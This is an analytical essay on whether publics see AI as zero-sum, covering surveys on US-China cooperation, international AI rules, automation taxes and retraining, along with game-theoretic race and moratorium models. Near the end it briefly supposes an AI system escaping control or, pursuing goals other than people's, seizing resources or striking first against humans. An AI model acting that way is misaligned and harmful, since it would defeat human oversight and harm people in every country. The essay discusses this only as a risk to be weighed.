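If Americans saw AI as strictly zero-sum, those who wanted to beat China should have been the ones who opposed working with it. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested something close to this in a survey published in 2019, long before most people had used an AI chatbot. All participants in the experiment, which GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes, read that analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. Some also read one of three short news articles:

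- The United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, with a quotation from a senior national security official.
- The arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk.
- The arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from the physicist Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

Participants then said how far they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China, even if it had to give up some of its advantages.

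On average, people weakly agreed with both investing more in military AI and cooperating internationally. The correlation between the two answers was −0.05, so support for one barely predicted support for the other. A strict zero-sum thinker would have to choose between them, since giving up advantages defeats the purpose of the investment. Some people may have agreed with whatever they read, which would hide a negative correlation. But the result also fits a sensible policy of preparing for a race while trying to prevent it.

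Only the message quoting Musk had a clear effect. It lowered agreement with military investment by 27% and made participants more likely to treat the two policies as alternatives. The article quoting Hawking gave the same warning about war but changed little, so the effect may have depended on the messenger or the exact wording as much as on the risk. The nationalist message also did little, perhaps because people had already heard it. This result is mild evidence against the idea that talk of a race easily turns the public against cooperation, at least in 2019.

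### AI rules in seven countries

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* reports a larger and more recent experiment by Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people, about 2,000 each in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. In this conjoint experiment, respondents chose between packages whose features varied at random.

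Each participant saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each about the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied in whether they aimed to protect people's safety or strengthen innovation, whether governments or technology firms made the rules, and whether the rules applied nationally or internationally. A participant might have had to choose, for example, between international safety rules made by technology firms and national innovation rules made by governments.

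A computer assigned the features at random, so proposals with international rules were otherwise the same, on average, as those with national rules. If people choose the international ones more often, the international rules must be the reason.

Aiming at safety instead of innovation had the largest effect, making a proposal 12.5 percentage points more likely to win. International rules added 2.9 points, and rules made by governments instead of firms added about the same. The table shows how the results differed by country.

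| Country | Advantage of safety over innovation | Advantage of international over national rules |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 3.4 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 4.2 |
| United States | 16.8 | 0.4 (not significant) |
| South Africa | 14.2 | 7.0 |
| Brazil | 9.3 | 4.6 |
| India | 3.0 (not significant) | 5.4 |
| China | 1.3 (not significant) | −4.0 |

*Percentage points.*

The two countries that lead in AI were the only ones whose publics did not prefer international rules. Americans were indifferent, and Chinese participants preferred national rules. The margin of error for the American result runs from about −0.9 to +1.7 points, which excludes an effect as large as the seven-country average, so a small sample alone does not explain the result.

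Lundgren and Tallberg compare this with findings on trade and the environment, where people's preferences reflect their country's competitive position. That would fit the rivalry view, because people in leading countries could lose their lead. But South Africans may want international rules simply because their own laws can't do much about systems built in California or Hangzhou, whereas Americans can regulate the most important companies on their own. The American average could also come from two groups of similar size, one that wants international rules and one that dislikes them.

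Participants in the experiment read about rules "agreed internationally by many countries", with no mention of China, inspections or the consequences of falling behind, so it did not test support for a treaty with a rival. It does show that Americans do not automatically reject international rules. Lundgren and Tallberg's estimates imply that a proposal for international safety rules made by governments would win about 60% of the time in the United States and 54% in China, where a national version of the same rules would win 58% of the time.

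Three characteristics of participants bear on why people support such rules:

- **Perceived risk.** People who saw AI as more of a risk than an opportunity preferred safety more strongly, but risk made less difference to whether they preferred national or international rules. Fear of AI therefore leads people to want safer AI without necessarily leading them to want a treaty.
- **Internationalism.** People who thought that their country should work with others on global problems, even at some cost to its sovereignty, preferred international rules. Those who disagreed had essentially no preference.
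- **Ideology.** Whether people were on the left or the right made little difference to any of the three choices.

Internationalism is the most relevant of these to zero-sum belief, but it mixes several attitudes. People may oppose giving up sovereignty because they distrust foreign governments, because they think other countries would gain at their expense, or because they want their own voters to decide. Participants with more confidence in the United Nations had only a slightly stronger preference for international rules, which suggests that trust in international bodies explains only a small part of that preference. The researchers did not ask about trust in any particular rival.

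International rules were more popular for warfare, where they added 5.0 points to support, than for the workplace (2.2) or policing (1.6). This fits badly with a simple zero-sum account, which would predict the most resistance where security is at stake. People may see that an arms race harms both sides, whereas each country can manage its own workplaces. However, the warfare result for Americans alone was not significant, and Chinese participants clearly preferred national rules for warfare.

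### What Chinese respondents think

Chinese public opinion matters to American voters who wonder whether China would keep a treaty, though the Chinese government does not have to follow that opinion. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) surveyed people in nine countries on military AI, including more than 900 in China. On scales from 1 to 7, the Chinese respondents rated a range of military uses of AI as appropriate (5.39 on average). They also agreed that machines must never make life-and-death decisions without human control (5.49) and expressed confidence in the international order (5.66). Like the Americans in the 2019 experiment, they seem to have been comfortable with both military AI and limits on it.

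This looks inconsistent with the Chinese preference for national rules in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment. The difference may come from how people use rating scales. Chinese participants in the experiment rated every proposal higher than people elsewhere did, which Lundgren and Tallberg attribute to a style of answering. A forced choice between two proposals removes that tendency, so it is better evidence of what Chinese respondents prefer. Respondents may also have confidence in the international order and still want their own government to write the rules for AI. People in an authoritarian state may hesitate to criticise official policy in a survey, which makes all these figures uncertain.

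### Would people act only if others do?

Climate policy offers the best evidence on whether voters will accept sacrifices only if rival countries make them too. *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change* (Tingley and Tomz, 2013) found much less of this conditional support than expected, though politicians often assume voters think this way. In a 2009 survey, 76% of Americans wanted their country to do as much as it could about climate change even if others did less, and 24% wanted it to do only as much as others. Across 13 countries, the conditional group averaged 21%.

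They then asked 708 Americans, recruited online, what the United States should do if most other countries changed their use of fossil fuels. They scored the answers from −100 (use much more) to 100 (use much less). If other countries kept their use the same, the average answer was 53. It rose to 64 if others cut by a small amount and passed 70 if they cut by a large amount. When others used more, the average did not fall. Some people wanted to do less in return, but about as many wanted to do more to make up for it.

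About 55% of the participants gave the same answer in every scenario, while 23% consistently followed other countries' lead and 5% consistently did the opposite. The sample contained twice as many Democrats as Republicans, but Republicans were no more likely than Democrats to ignore what others did, and 28% of them followed others' lead, compared with 21% of Democrats.

Later experiments found a larger role for other countries' behaviour. *Improving public support for climate action through multilateralism* reports that joint international action makes people more willing to accept costly climate policies. This fits Tingley and Tomz's results, in which foreign effort raised support and foreign failure did not reduce it. According to *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, which covers experiments in ten major emitting countries, governments' pledges raised support in other countries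 for ambitious action only when the pledges were unconditional. If public opinion on AI works the same way, an American offer to slow down if China does would raise Chinese public support for restraint less than a limited step that the United States took first.

People seem to want treaties that penalise countries for breaking them. Tingley and Tomz found support for economic sanctions against heavy polluters and for shaming them in international forums, especially if the polluters were breaking a treaty. Bechtel and Scheve (2013) tested public support for different climate agreements in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. People preferred agreements that cost less, shared costs fairly, included more countries and imposed a small sanction on countries that missed their targets. Tingley and Tomz reanalysed Bechtel and Scheve's data and found that the preference for broad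 participation was about as strong when an agreement cost households more.

Fair terms correspond to the zero-sum objection to an AI treaty, and penalties correspond to distrust. But a preference for fair terms is not evidence of zero-sum belief, because a person can want other countries to contribute fairly without minding that they gain.

### Why an AI treaty would be different

A country that slows AI alone may lose a military or commercial lead, whereas a country that cuts its emissions alone still slows climate change a little and does not become weaker than a rival simply because the rival keeps burning coal. People therefore have a stronger reason to make their support for slowing AI conditional on other countries slowing too, and the divided answers to questions about slowing down while China catches up suggest that many do. This makes high unconditional support for climate policy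 a poor guide to support for slowing AI alone.

Climate agreements also include nearly every country, whereas an AI treaty would mainly bind two. Snidal and Grieco agreed that relative gains are an obstacle to cooperation between two countries.

Nuclear arms control is closer in that respect, but cheating on it is easier to detect and usually less urgent. Inspectors can count missiles, but they would find it harder to establish what a company is training in a data centre or whether a government has copied a finished model. A few dozen hidden warheads would not change much between countries that can already destroy each other. But if AI progress builds on itself, a few months of secret work could produce a lead that the other side never closes. Voters who believe this would probably demand stricter verification for AI than for warheads.

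An AI treaty would also bring different benefits from an arms treaty. In Kreps and colleagues' model, a treaty saves both countries money on weapons, and some Americans who favour nuclear talks gave saving money as a reason. Limiting AI would cost money, since countries would give up products, profits and perhaps medical advances. The 0.2 that everybody gained in the worked example would become a loss, and the treaty would be worth signing only for people who think it prevents something worse. Support for an AI treaty would therefore depend more on how dangerous people think AI is than it would if the treaty saved money, even among people who trust China completely.

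Because of these differences, a pollster needs to ask about AI directly. The simplest way to separate distrust from zero-sum belief would be to describe a treaty that limits both countries equally, then ask opponents whether they would accept it if they were certain that China would comply. People who changed their answer would have been worried about cheating. The pollster could ask the rest whether they objected to what China would gain or to limiting AI at all.

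## Do zero-sum beliefs raise support for sharing AI's gains?

A government can decide how to share AI's gains at home without an agreement with China. People with generally zero-sum beliefs tend to support redistribution, so the restraint view predicts that they will also want AI's gains shared. No known study has tested this by measuring people's zero-sum beliefs and asking them about AI taxes or payments. The closest evidence comes from comparing people who expect AI to harm workers with people who expect it to help them.

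### What each policy would do

Most proposals tax companies that replace staff, pay money to the public, retrain workers or limit replacement. They treat owners and workers differently.

| Policy | Effect on owners | Effect on workers |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on companies that replace staff with machines | They pay for each replacement | Fewer lose their jobs, and those who do benefit only if the money reaches them |
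| Direct payments, or a public fund that owns shares in AI companies and pays dividends | They lose only if they have to finance it | They may lose their jobs but receive an income |
| Retraining | They lose only if they have to finance it | They lose the old job and get a better chance of a new one |
| Limits on replacing workers | They lose the savings | They keep their jobs |

A tax on automation can either share gains or slow the technology, depending on the rate. Suppose a haulage company pays a driver $60,000 a year and could run a self-driving truck for $45,000 a year. If the annual tax is $10,000 a truck, the company still saves $5,000 by switching, and the government can give the $10,000 to the driver. If the tax is $20,000, the company keeps the driver and the government collects nothing. Someone who supports "a robot tax" in a poll could have either result in mind.

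Payments funded by taxes on everybody should appeal less to people who think owners gain at workers' expense, because the owners would keep those gains.

### Which policies are popular

In a 2026 survey of 2,000 members of the British public, King's College London found majority support for government-guaranteed retraining and for a levy to fund it on companies that replace staff with AI. Computing's *UK public gripped by fear over AI's impact on jobs* also reports that two-thirds wanted close regulation of AI companies even if it slowed innovation. Around six in ten expected the benefits of AI to go mainly to wealthy investors and large corporations, and only 7% expected society to share them fairly. The levy should appeal to zero-sum thinkers because the companies that gain would pay to retrain the workers who lose, but it would also appeal to people who simply think companies should fix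 the problems they cause.

Americans and Canadians also like retraining. In November 2023, a team including the political scientists Beatrice Magistro and Sophie Borwein surveyed 6,000 people in the two countries, and described the results in *The Coming AI Backlash*, a 2025 essay for Foreign Affairs. The team wrote 81 scenarios about either AI or offshoring (moving jobs abroad). In one, AI halved the price of smartphones, eliminated a quarter of factory jobs and increased data science jobs by 25%. Each person read four scenarios and rated five policies from 1 (strongly oppose) to 5 (strongly support).

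Retraining had the most support, averaging about 4, followed by regulation and then more social spending, which Republicans liked much less than others did. Limits on immigration averaged 3.4 and limits on trade 3.2, just above the midpoint of 3. But Republicans rated immigration limits highest, at 4.0, and trade limits at 3.5, about the same as retraining.

The popularity of retraining is weak evidence about zero-sum beliefs, because optimists can see it as the way into new jobs and pessimists as the least that displaced workers deserve. The term is also vague, and Magistro asked in Northeastern University's *Americans and Canadians agree* whether it means teaching people to use AI or preparing them for work that AI affects less. The five policies in the scenarios did not include a public fund or a tax on AI companies. People could support all five, so they never had to choose between helping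 displaced workers and preventing the displacement.

### Is seeing AI as a threat a zero-sum belief?

In a Public Opinion Quarterly paper, Borwein and colleagues sorted Americans and Canadians into four types by their beliefs about AI. They found that people who expect harm from AI want different policies from people who expect benefits. Their survey asked whether AI would complement or replace workers and how it would affect wages, hiring, prices and product quality.

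*Mapping the Mindsets* (Magistro, 2026) calls the four groups Complementers, Substituters, Skeptics and Uncertains. Complementers expect AI to make workers more capable. According to Northeastern University, they leaned towards education, reskilling and social insurance. Substituters expect AI to replace workers, and were significantly more likely to support immigration restrictions, automation taxes and heavy regulation of AI. In the study, seeing AI as a threat predicted support for delaying job losses over helping workers adapt.

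The study defines the threat only by who loses, as AI "harming consumers" and replacing workers' skills, so these threat beliefs are not the same as zero-sum beliefs. Someone who expects worse products and fewer jobs may think that AI leaves nearly everybody worse off, which is a negative-sum belief. Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, writes that the threatened group tends to believe companies will replace people simply to save money. That belief would make the companies' owners the winners, and many Substituters probably hold it, but a person could be a Substituter without thinking about owners.

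The Complementers clearly see AI as positive-sum, since they expect new jobs, higher wages and lower prices. The study therefore compares them with people who hold various pessimistic views of AI, only one of which is zero-sum.

Partisan patterns are another reason not to treat Substituters as high scorers on the zero-sum index. Magistro told Northeastern that Substituters skewed conservative, while Democrats score higher than Republicans on the index. These are group averages, however, and opinions have shifted since 2023. By September 2026, more Democrats than Republicans said AI was developing too fast. Magistro calls attitudes to AI "still very malleable".

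If many Substituters do think in zero-sum terms, the restraint view is only partly right about them. They want to slow and tax the replacement of workers, as that view predicts, but the optimists, not the Substituters, lean towards social insurance.

### Why people who expect losses may prefer limits to payments

In most experiments, a sense of threat affects views on restricting technology more than views on payments. Anelli and colleagues (2025) showed workers videos of a language model doing the task they did most often in their job. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) report in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* that the videos affected support for an automation tax and for AI regulation but not for ordinary redistribution.

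Battiston and colleagues ran their own experiment with 11,418 participants in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read a fictitious politician's statement about automation and AI, which was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced, and others read no statement. Everyone could then choose any number of nine policies. Among those who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement, which warned of fewer jobs and worse conditions, raised that share by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

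All three statements (pessimistic, optimistic and balanced) slightly raised support for redistribution, which included a universal income, higher unemployment benefits and minimum wages. The rise was about as large after the optimistic statement as after the pessimistic one, so expecting workers to lose cannot have caused it. Simply reading about the subject may have raised support. Support for two other policies did depend on the message. Support for taxing robots differed clearly between readers of the pessimistic and optimistic statements, and support for tax credits for innovation rose by 3.3 points after the optimistic statement and 3.6 after the balanced one. About two months later, none of these differences remained among the 2,991 people who took a second survey.

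In an experiment by Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, forecasts of advanced AI hardly changed support for retraining, a basic income or limits on automation. According to UC Merced, three groups of Americans read in March 2024 that experts expected AI to be able to replace people in jobs from software engineering to nursing by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and a fourth group read no date. Together, the forecasts modestly raised worry about unemployment, but only the 2060 forecast had a statistically significant effect on its own, perhaps because it seemed the most believable. This result makes it doubtful that a nearer date frightens people more.

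The experiment shows that telling people their jobs may soon disappear is not an effective way to win support for a basic income. It does not show that worry is irrelevant. With 2,440 people in four groups, the experiment could reliably detect a difference of about 0.16 standard deviations between two groups, and a small rise in worry would probably change policy views by less than that.

Preferring limits can be reasonable. Chaudoin and Mangini (2021), in *Why Populists Neglect Automation*, point out that preventing a loss and compensating for it are substitutes. If a factory is about to replace 1,000 workers and a new rule saves 700 of the jobs, only 300 people need compensation. Someone who wants a strict rule will therefore ask for less money for displaced workers, even if they care about those workers as much as anyone else does.

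People may also doubt that compensation would ever arrive. In May 2026, CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* found that two-thirds of adults thought government policy certainly or probably would not ensure appropriate use. Large majorities thought AI companies were encouraging the use of AI to gain power and replace workers. Magistro and her co-authors describe a reason for such doubt in *The Coming AI Backlash*. Before a technology spreads, the people who expect to profit from it need political support, so they have an incentive to promise help to the losers. Afterwards they no longer need that support, and the help is often too small or never comes. A worker who expects this would sensibly prefer a rule that protects their job to promised compensation.

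Money might also replace only part of what the worker lost. A retired miner and a laid-off translator could receive the same monthly cheque, but the translator may still feel that she has lost status.

*The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that workers in Western Europe who are highly exposed to AI tend to expect better earnings and prospects, so exposure is more likely to weaken support for redistribution than to strengthen it. Support for sharing AI's gains may therefore depend more on whether exposed workers come to see AI as a competitor than on how many jobs AI can do.

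### Do immigrants and foreign countries get the blame?

*Restrict foreigners, not robots* (Wu, 2023) reports a survey experiment in which information about technology displacing workers made Republicans more likely to demand tighter immigration limits and Democrats more likely to support higher tariffs. Participants were still reluctant to restrict the technology itself. Wu concludes that people blame and penalise groups they already consider unwelcome, and that their party affects which group they choose.

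Blame may be only part of the explanation. Wu's participants had just read that technology was displacing workers, so they were not simply confused about the cause. If they believed in a fixed number of jobs (the lump-of-labour fallacy), they could reason that machines had taken some and that citizens should have first claim on the rest. That reasoning is zero-sum, but it does not require thinking that immigrants caused the layoffs.

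An experiment by Gamez-Djokic and Waytz fits the same explanation. Participants decided what percentage of different kinds of workers a company should lay off. The Association for Psychological Science's *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears* reports that they chose to lay off a larger share of immigrants when the company was adopting technology to automate tasks than when it was restructuring. They knew automation was the cause of the layoffs, and they protected other people's jobs by cutting immigrants' jobs.

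Outside experiments, people do seem to mistake the cause of their material worries. In *Automation, Globalization and the (Mis)perception of Risks*, Buzzelli (2023) found that people in six advanced economies who lose from automation attribute these worries to migrants. Buzzelli interprets this as a reaction to losing status.

Wrong beliefs about the cause are probably not the whole problem. In three experiments, Zhang found that raising awareness of workplace automation did not reduce opposition to globalisation or increase support for preparing workers (*No rage against machines*, Berkman Klein Center, 2019). One reason may be that views on immigration and trade have many sources besides jobs.

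Chaudoin and Mangini offer an explanation that could hold even if citizens are well informed. They assume that many citizens are economic nationalists, who want their country to be self-sufficient. American-made automation eliminates American jobs but strengthens American industry, so these citizens hesitate to restrict it and are more comfortable with helping the workers it displaces. Imports eliminate jobs and also make the country dependent on foreigners, so these citizens want tariffs.

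To test this, they wrote a realistic news article about layoffs at an American car plant and varied the cause. Participants then rated redistribution, such as unemployment benefits, and a policy that would block the cause, such as a tariff or a limit on automation. The table shows which way each version shifted participants' preferences relative to the others.

| What replaced the workers | From the United States | From abroad |
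|---|---|---|
| Machines | Towards helping the workers | Towards blocking the cause |
| Other workers | Towards helping the workers | Towards blocking the cause |

The worker loses the same job in every version of the experiment, but people's answers depend on who gains. The leading AI systems are still American, but if Chinese systems began to replace American office workers, Chaudoin and Mangini's theory predicts more demand for restrictions, possibly on American AI as well, and relatively less demand for compensation. Zero-sum beliefs about China would probably strengthen that reaction, although the experiment did not measure them.

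The result does not contradict Borwein and colleagues' finding that Substituters prefer delaying job losses to helping people adapt. Chaudoin and Mangini compared causes of layoffs, while Borwein and colleagues compared people with different expectations. An American may be more willing to compensate workers who lose their jobs to an American machine than those who lose them to a foreign one, and still want the machine regulated.

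Some of these studies are also poor guides to current public views on restricting technology. Wu's participants were reluctant to restrict it, but they answered before most Americans said that AI was moving too fast, and regulation of AI was already the second most popular policy in the 2023 scenarios. But immigration limits remain a likely rival to both AI restraint and redistribution, especially among Republicans. A voter who loses her job to software and believes that jobs are scarce may direct her anger at immigration rather than at the company that bought the software. Magistro and her co-authors warn that immigration limits could speed up automation, since a company with fewer workers to hire has more reason to buy machines.

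### Sharing gains between countries

All of these surveys asked about governments helping workers at home, not about sharing gains with other countries. A person can favour a large tax on AI companies but reject any payment abroad. Suppose such a tax raised $100 billion a year. Split evenly, that would be about $290 for each of roughly 340 million Americans, or $12.50 for each of eight billion people. Dividing a fixed sum is zero-sum, so an American would be right to think that sharing it abroad leaves less for her.

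Sharing AI technology, unlike sharing the money it earns, takes little from the country that shares it. If a clinic in Kenya uses an American program to read X-rays, it takes only some computing time from a clinic in Ohio that uses the same program, and the American company may earn a fee. People who tend to see other countries' gains as their own losses are likely to resist this too, especially if the other country is China. Most Americans might not mind if they also gained, judging by Mutz and Kim's trade experiment, in which average support was about the same whether the foreign partner gained or lost jobs.

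The zero-sum index combines answers about classes and about foreigners, so it does not separate these two kinds of sharing. A high scorer could strongly support a tax on AI companies but strongly oppose spending the proceeds abroad.

People's self-interest also differs by country. Americans can tax the biggest AI companies at home, but a country that imports nearly all of its AI has few such companies to tax. Its citizens therefore have a reason to want gains shared between countries, whether or not they think in zero-sum terms.

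## Is AI rivalry really zero-sum, and can the beliefs change?

How zero-sum the rivalry between the United States and China is depends on which part of it a person has in mind, because they compete both for goods that only one side can use and for goods that both can use at once. A government can spend each tax dollar only once, at home or abroad, but hospitals in two countries can use the same AI program at the same time.

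### What the two countries compete for

Advanced chips are close to zero-sum in the short run. While demand exceeds supply, every chip that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sells to a Chinese company is one that an American company cannot buy. In December 2025, Donald Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 processors to China, subject to a 25% fee. Senator Elizabeth Warren was among those who accused him of selling out national security. Babic and Wong (2026) treat this reaction as an example of zero-sum framing. Over several years, though, chipmakers can build more factories. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that refusing to sell pushes China to develop its own chips sooner. If so, a refusal could leave China with less computing power now but lose American companies a market later.

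Market shares always add up to 100%, but markets can grow. Suppose American companies hold 80% of a $100 billion market and earn $80 billion. If their share falls to 60% while the market doubles, they earn $120 billion, which is $40 billion more than before. Asia Society thinks most AI competition is like this, with room for several winners.

Military advantage is zero-sum by definition, since one side can be stronger only if the other is weaker, but both sides can still lose by pursuing it. AI is harder to count than missiles, and Rendall and colleagues warn that each side could overestimate its own strength and go to war expecting to win. China-US Focus likewise describes military AI as both an area of competition and a shared danger for China and the United States.

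Job openings resemble chips. Two applicants cannot both fill one vacancy, and neither can fill it if the employer uses software instead. But the total number of vacancies in the economy can rise or fall.

Scientific knowledge is different because one country can use a discovery without using it up. Tsinghua CISS, a research centre at a Beijing university, points out that AI research, talent and open-source software still cross borders, and that talk of a race makes countries less willing to share information about risks. A Chinese institution has an interest in fewer American restrictions, but the point about published research holds regardless. Someone who cares only about the gap between countries may still regret publication, because it helps the one behind catch up.

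An AI system that escaped human control could harm every country, which would make the outcome negative-sum, but the harm might not be equal. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by the Washington defence think tank CNAS, lists loss of control among five ways AGI could shift power between the United States and China. An accident that stayed within one country could leave its rival relatively stronger.

### When a moratorium would serve both countries

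*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a contest for a lead that also risks a shared catastrophe. Two states each choose once between racing to superintelligence and pausing to make it safe, and one eventually wins. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe gives both states −*C*. The chance of catastrophe is 15% if the winner raced and zero if the winner paused.

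If no catastrophe occurs, the contest is strictly zero-sum, because the winner gains *W* at the other state's expense. The risk of catastrophe is the only reason for the two states to cooperate.

Suppose the states are equally capable and the loser gets nothing (*W* = 1). If both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning, for an expected payoff of 0.5. If one races alone, its chance of winning rises to about 82% when small advantages reliably decide the race. Its expected payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*), or about 0.695 − 0.123*C*, which is less than 0.5 once *C* exceeds about 1.6. A moratorium is therefore stable if both governments think the gap between defeat and catastrophe is more than about 1.6 times the gap between victory and defeat.

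A state that pauses alone gains much less safety. Its rival wins 82% of the time, so the chance of catastrophe falls only from 15% to about 12%, while its own chance of winning falls from 50% to 18%. Pausing alone is worthwhile only if *C* is above about 8.9. When *C* is between 1.6 and 8.9, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, and the outcome depends on whether each state trusts the other to hold back.

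The table gives the value of *C* at which a state would make each choice under other conditions.

| Situation | Keeps to a mutual pause | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Equal states, loser gets nothing | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Equal states, loser gets 0.3 (*W* = 0.7) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Equal states, loser gets nothing, race harder to predict | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| State that is ahead, with a 73% chance if both choose alike | 0.4 | 4.3 |
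| State that is behind, with a 27% chance if both choose alike | 2.8 | 13.4 |

*Calculated from Roussel and colleagues' formulas. The last two rows assume that the loser gets nothing.*

The trailing state is harder to keep in a moratorium, because racing improves its chances more. If the leader's chance of winning is 88%, the leader pauses on its own when *C* is above about 1.4, but the trailing state breaks a mutual pause unless *C* is at least 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses and the trailing state races. Americans who think their country leads and China would cheat are describing this case.

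Roussel and colleagues base their 15% risk estimate on surveys of AI researchers. At 5%, which they say is close to many median forecasts of human extinction, the threshold for a stable moratorium between equal states rises from 1.6 to about 2.9. The model also ties the speed a state gains by racing to the safety it gives up, so it does not cover a government that believes it can race quickly at little risk.

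Roussel and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications. In their model, each state chooses only once, both agree on how bad a catastrophe would be, and each acts as a single person, without elections or lobbying. They leave out verification, and they present self-interest as necessary for a moratorium but possibly not sufficient. Because one state still builds superintelligence after a mutual pause, the model supports a temporary moratorium better than a permanent ban.

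They also argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI. The government actions they cite date from 2023 and 2024, including a declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain. These actions predate the Trump administration's talk of global dominance, so they are weak evidence of what Washington now believes. Two of the seven authors also belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

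*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can speed up or slow down at any time, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. A company's profit rises with its own progress and falls by a smaller amount with its rival's, so equal progress benefits both. A disaster, which would end both companies' profits, becomes possible when the most advanced system gets ahead of safety research.

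In Roussel and colleagues' model, only racing is stable when the danger is low. At intermediate levels, racing and holding back are both stable, and at high levels only holding back is. Faster safety research makes restraint easier, but it doesn't rule out a race, even if safety advances almost as quickly as AI can. Secrecy makes restraint harder, because a company that can hide its progress for longer builds a bigger lead before its rival responds. This supports the case for inspections, though the model doesn't include them.

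### If the lead is decisive

The strongest case for racing depends on the lead being permanent. Rendall and colleagues discuss a version by the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argued in 2024 that the United States should compete fiercely to stay ahead, because AI systems that help build better AI could turn a small lead into a huge one. The leader might then locate its rival's missile submarines or build an impenetrable missile defence, so that nuclear weapons no longer protected the rival. Aschenbrenner also thought a comfortable lead would make the world safer, because the leader could use some of it to control its AI and then negotiate rules from a position of strength.

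A model by three RAND researchers, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, shows how much depends on the size of the prize. The first country to reach AGI receives *A* and the second receives *B*, which is smaller but still positive. If either country speeds up at the expense of safety, both pay a cost *c*. A cautious country facing one that speeds up has a chance *x* of being first, where *x* is below one half. Speeding up is the better choice, whatever the other country does, when

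(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*.

With *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.2, the left side is 2.4. If *c* is 1, both countries speed up, and each is worse off than if neither had, because each still has a 50% chance of being first but now also bears *c*. If *c* is 3, mutual caution is stable. A decisive lead would make *A* much larger. At *A* = 100 the left side is 29.4, so only a far greater shared danger would hold the countries back. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) extends this kind of analysis to dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and proliferation, and finds that they could make cooperation possible.

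Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, object that a decisive lead would also make racing more dangerous, because a country that expects permanent defeat has a reason to attack before its rival finishes. They add that a race makes a loss of control more likely and threatens democracy in the country that wins. Others doubt that a lead would be decisive. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. They also cite analysts who expect spies to make any advantage short-lived. CNAS argues that a country with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and military power, and might not always succeed.

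Some people would support racing even if they accepted all the warnings. Rendall and colleagues quote a passage by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that recalls the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red". In Roussel and colleagues' model, somebody who thinks defeat would be as bad as catastrophe sets *C* at zero. Racing is then the better choice for equally matched states, whatever the rival does, but a state far enough ahead would still keep to a mutual pause because it would probably win anyway. So two voters can agree on every fact about AI but disagree about a moratorium because one fears Chinese dominance more.

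Beliefs about whether the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage seem to affect policy advice too. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises about the arrival of AGI in which participants who expected such an advantage recommended a more aggressive response.

### When a zero-sum voter is right

A voter who calls the AI race zero-sum may be right. The contest with China is close to zero-sum if a lead would be decisive and catastrophe is unlikely, but nobody knows whether a lead would be decisive. People can also make the opposite mistake and overlook that one person's gain is another's loss. Schubert's *Positive sum-bias* gives the example of grade inflation. Giving one student a higher grade seems to hurt nobody, but employers compare applicants' grades, so it can make another student's grade worth less.

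Whether AI is zero-sum between workers and owners depends on whether one considers a single job or the whole economy. A truck driver may be right that a self-driving truck would take his wages, but that does not mean workers in general must lose. Dividing any one year's profits between wages and dividends is zero-sum in either case.

Whether rivalry between humans and AI is zero-sum depends mostly on the AI's goals. If an AI system pursues goals that people share, its growing abilities serve them. Rendall and colleagues point out that a system with other goals could do harm without being hostile, by using resources that people need. They also describe a situation in which humans and AI would both prefer to cooperate, but each has a reason to strike because it fears the other will act first. That conflict would be more like a race between two states than a contest over a fixed pie.

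Somebody who agrees with zero-sum statements about all three pairings may therefore be right about one and wrong about another.

### What people think others believe

A treaty's prospects depend on what each side thinks its rival believes, as well as on voters' own zero-sum beliefs. In the model of two racing states, a government willing to hold back may still race if it thinks its rival sees the contest as zero-sum.

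People seem to exaggerate how often others think in zero-sum terms. *Second-Order Zero-Sum Misbeliefs* (Yang, Liu and Chen, 2025) reports 12 studies with 2,615 participants in total. Seven found this exaggeration, using both direct and indirect measures. Two suggested that this happens because people tend to picture others in the abstract, as purely self-interested agents. In the remaining three, people who overestimated others' zero-sum beliefs cooperated less, both in abstract games and in more everyday situations.

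Yang and colleagues suggest that telling people what others really think may help correct the mistake and encourage cooperation, but this is not one of their findings. Research on dishonesty offers some support. PsyPost's *New psychology research shows people consistently overestimate how much others lie* reports that people who learned the true rate of dishonesty became more trusting and less cynical.

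The mistake also occurs between the United States and China, the two countries whose relations matter most for AI. *Beliefs about Climate Beliefs* draws on six surveys across both and finds that ordinary citizens, political elites and intellectual elites all underestimate how many others hold pro-climate views. If Americans and Chinese misjudge each other in the same way over AI, each public may expect less support for a treaty than exists.

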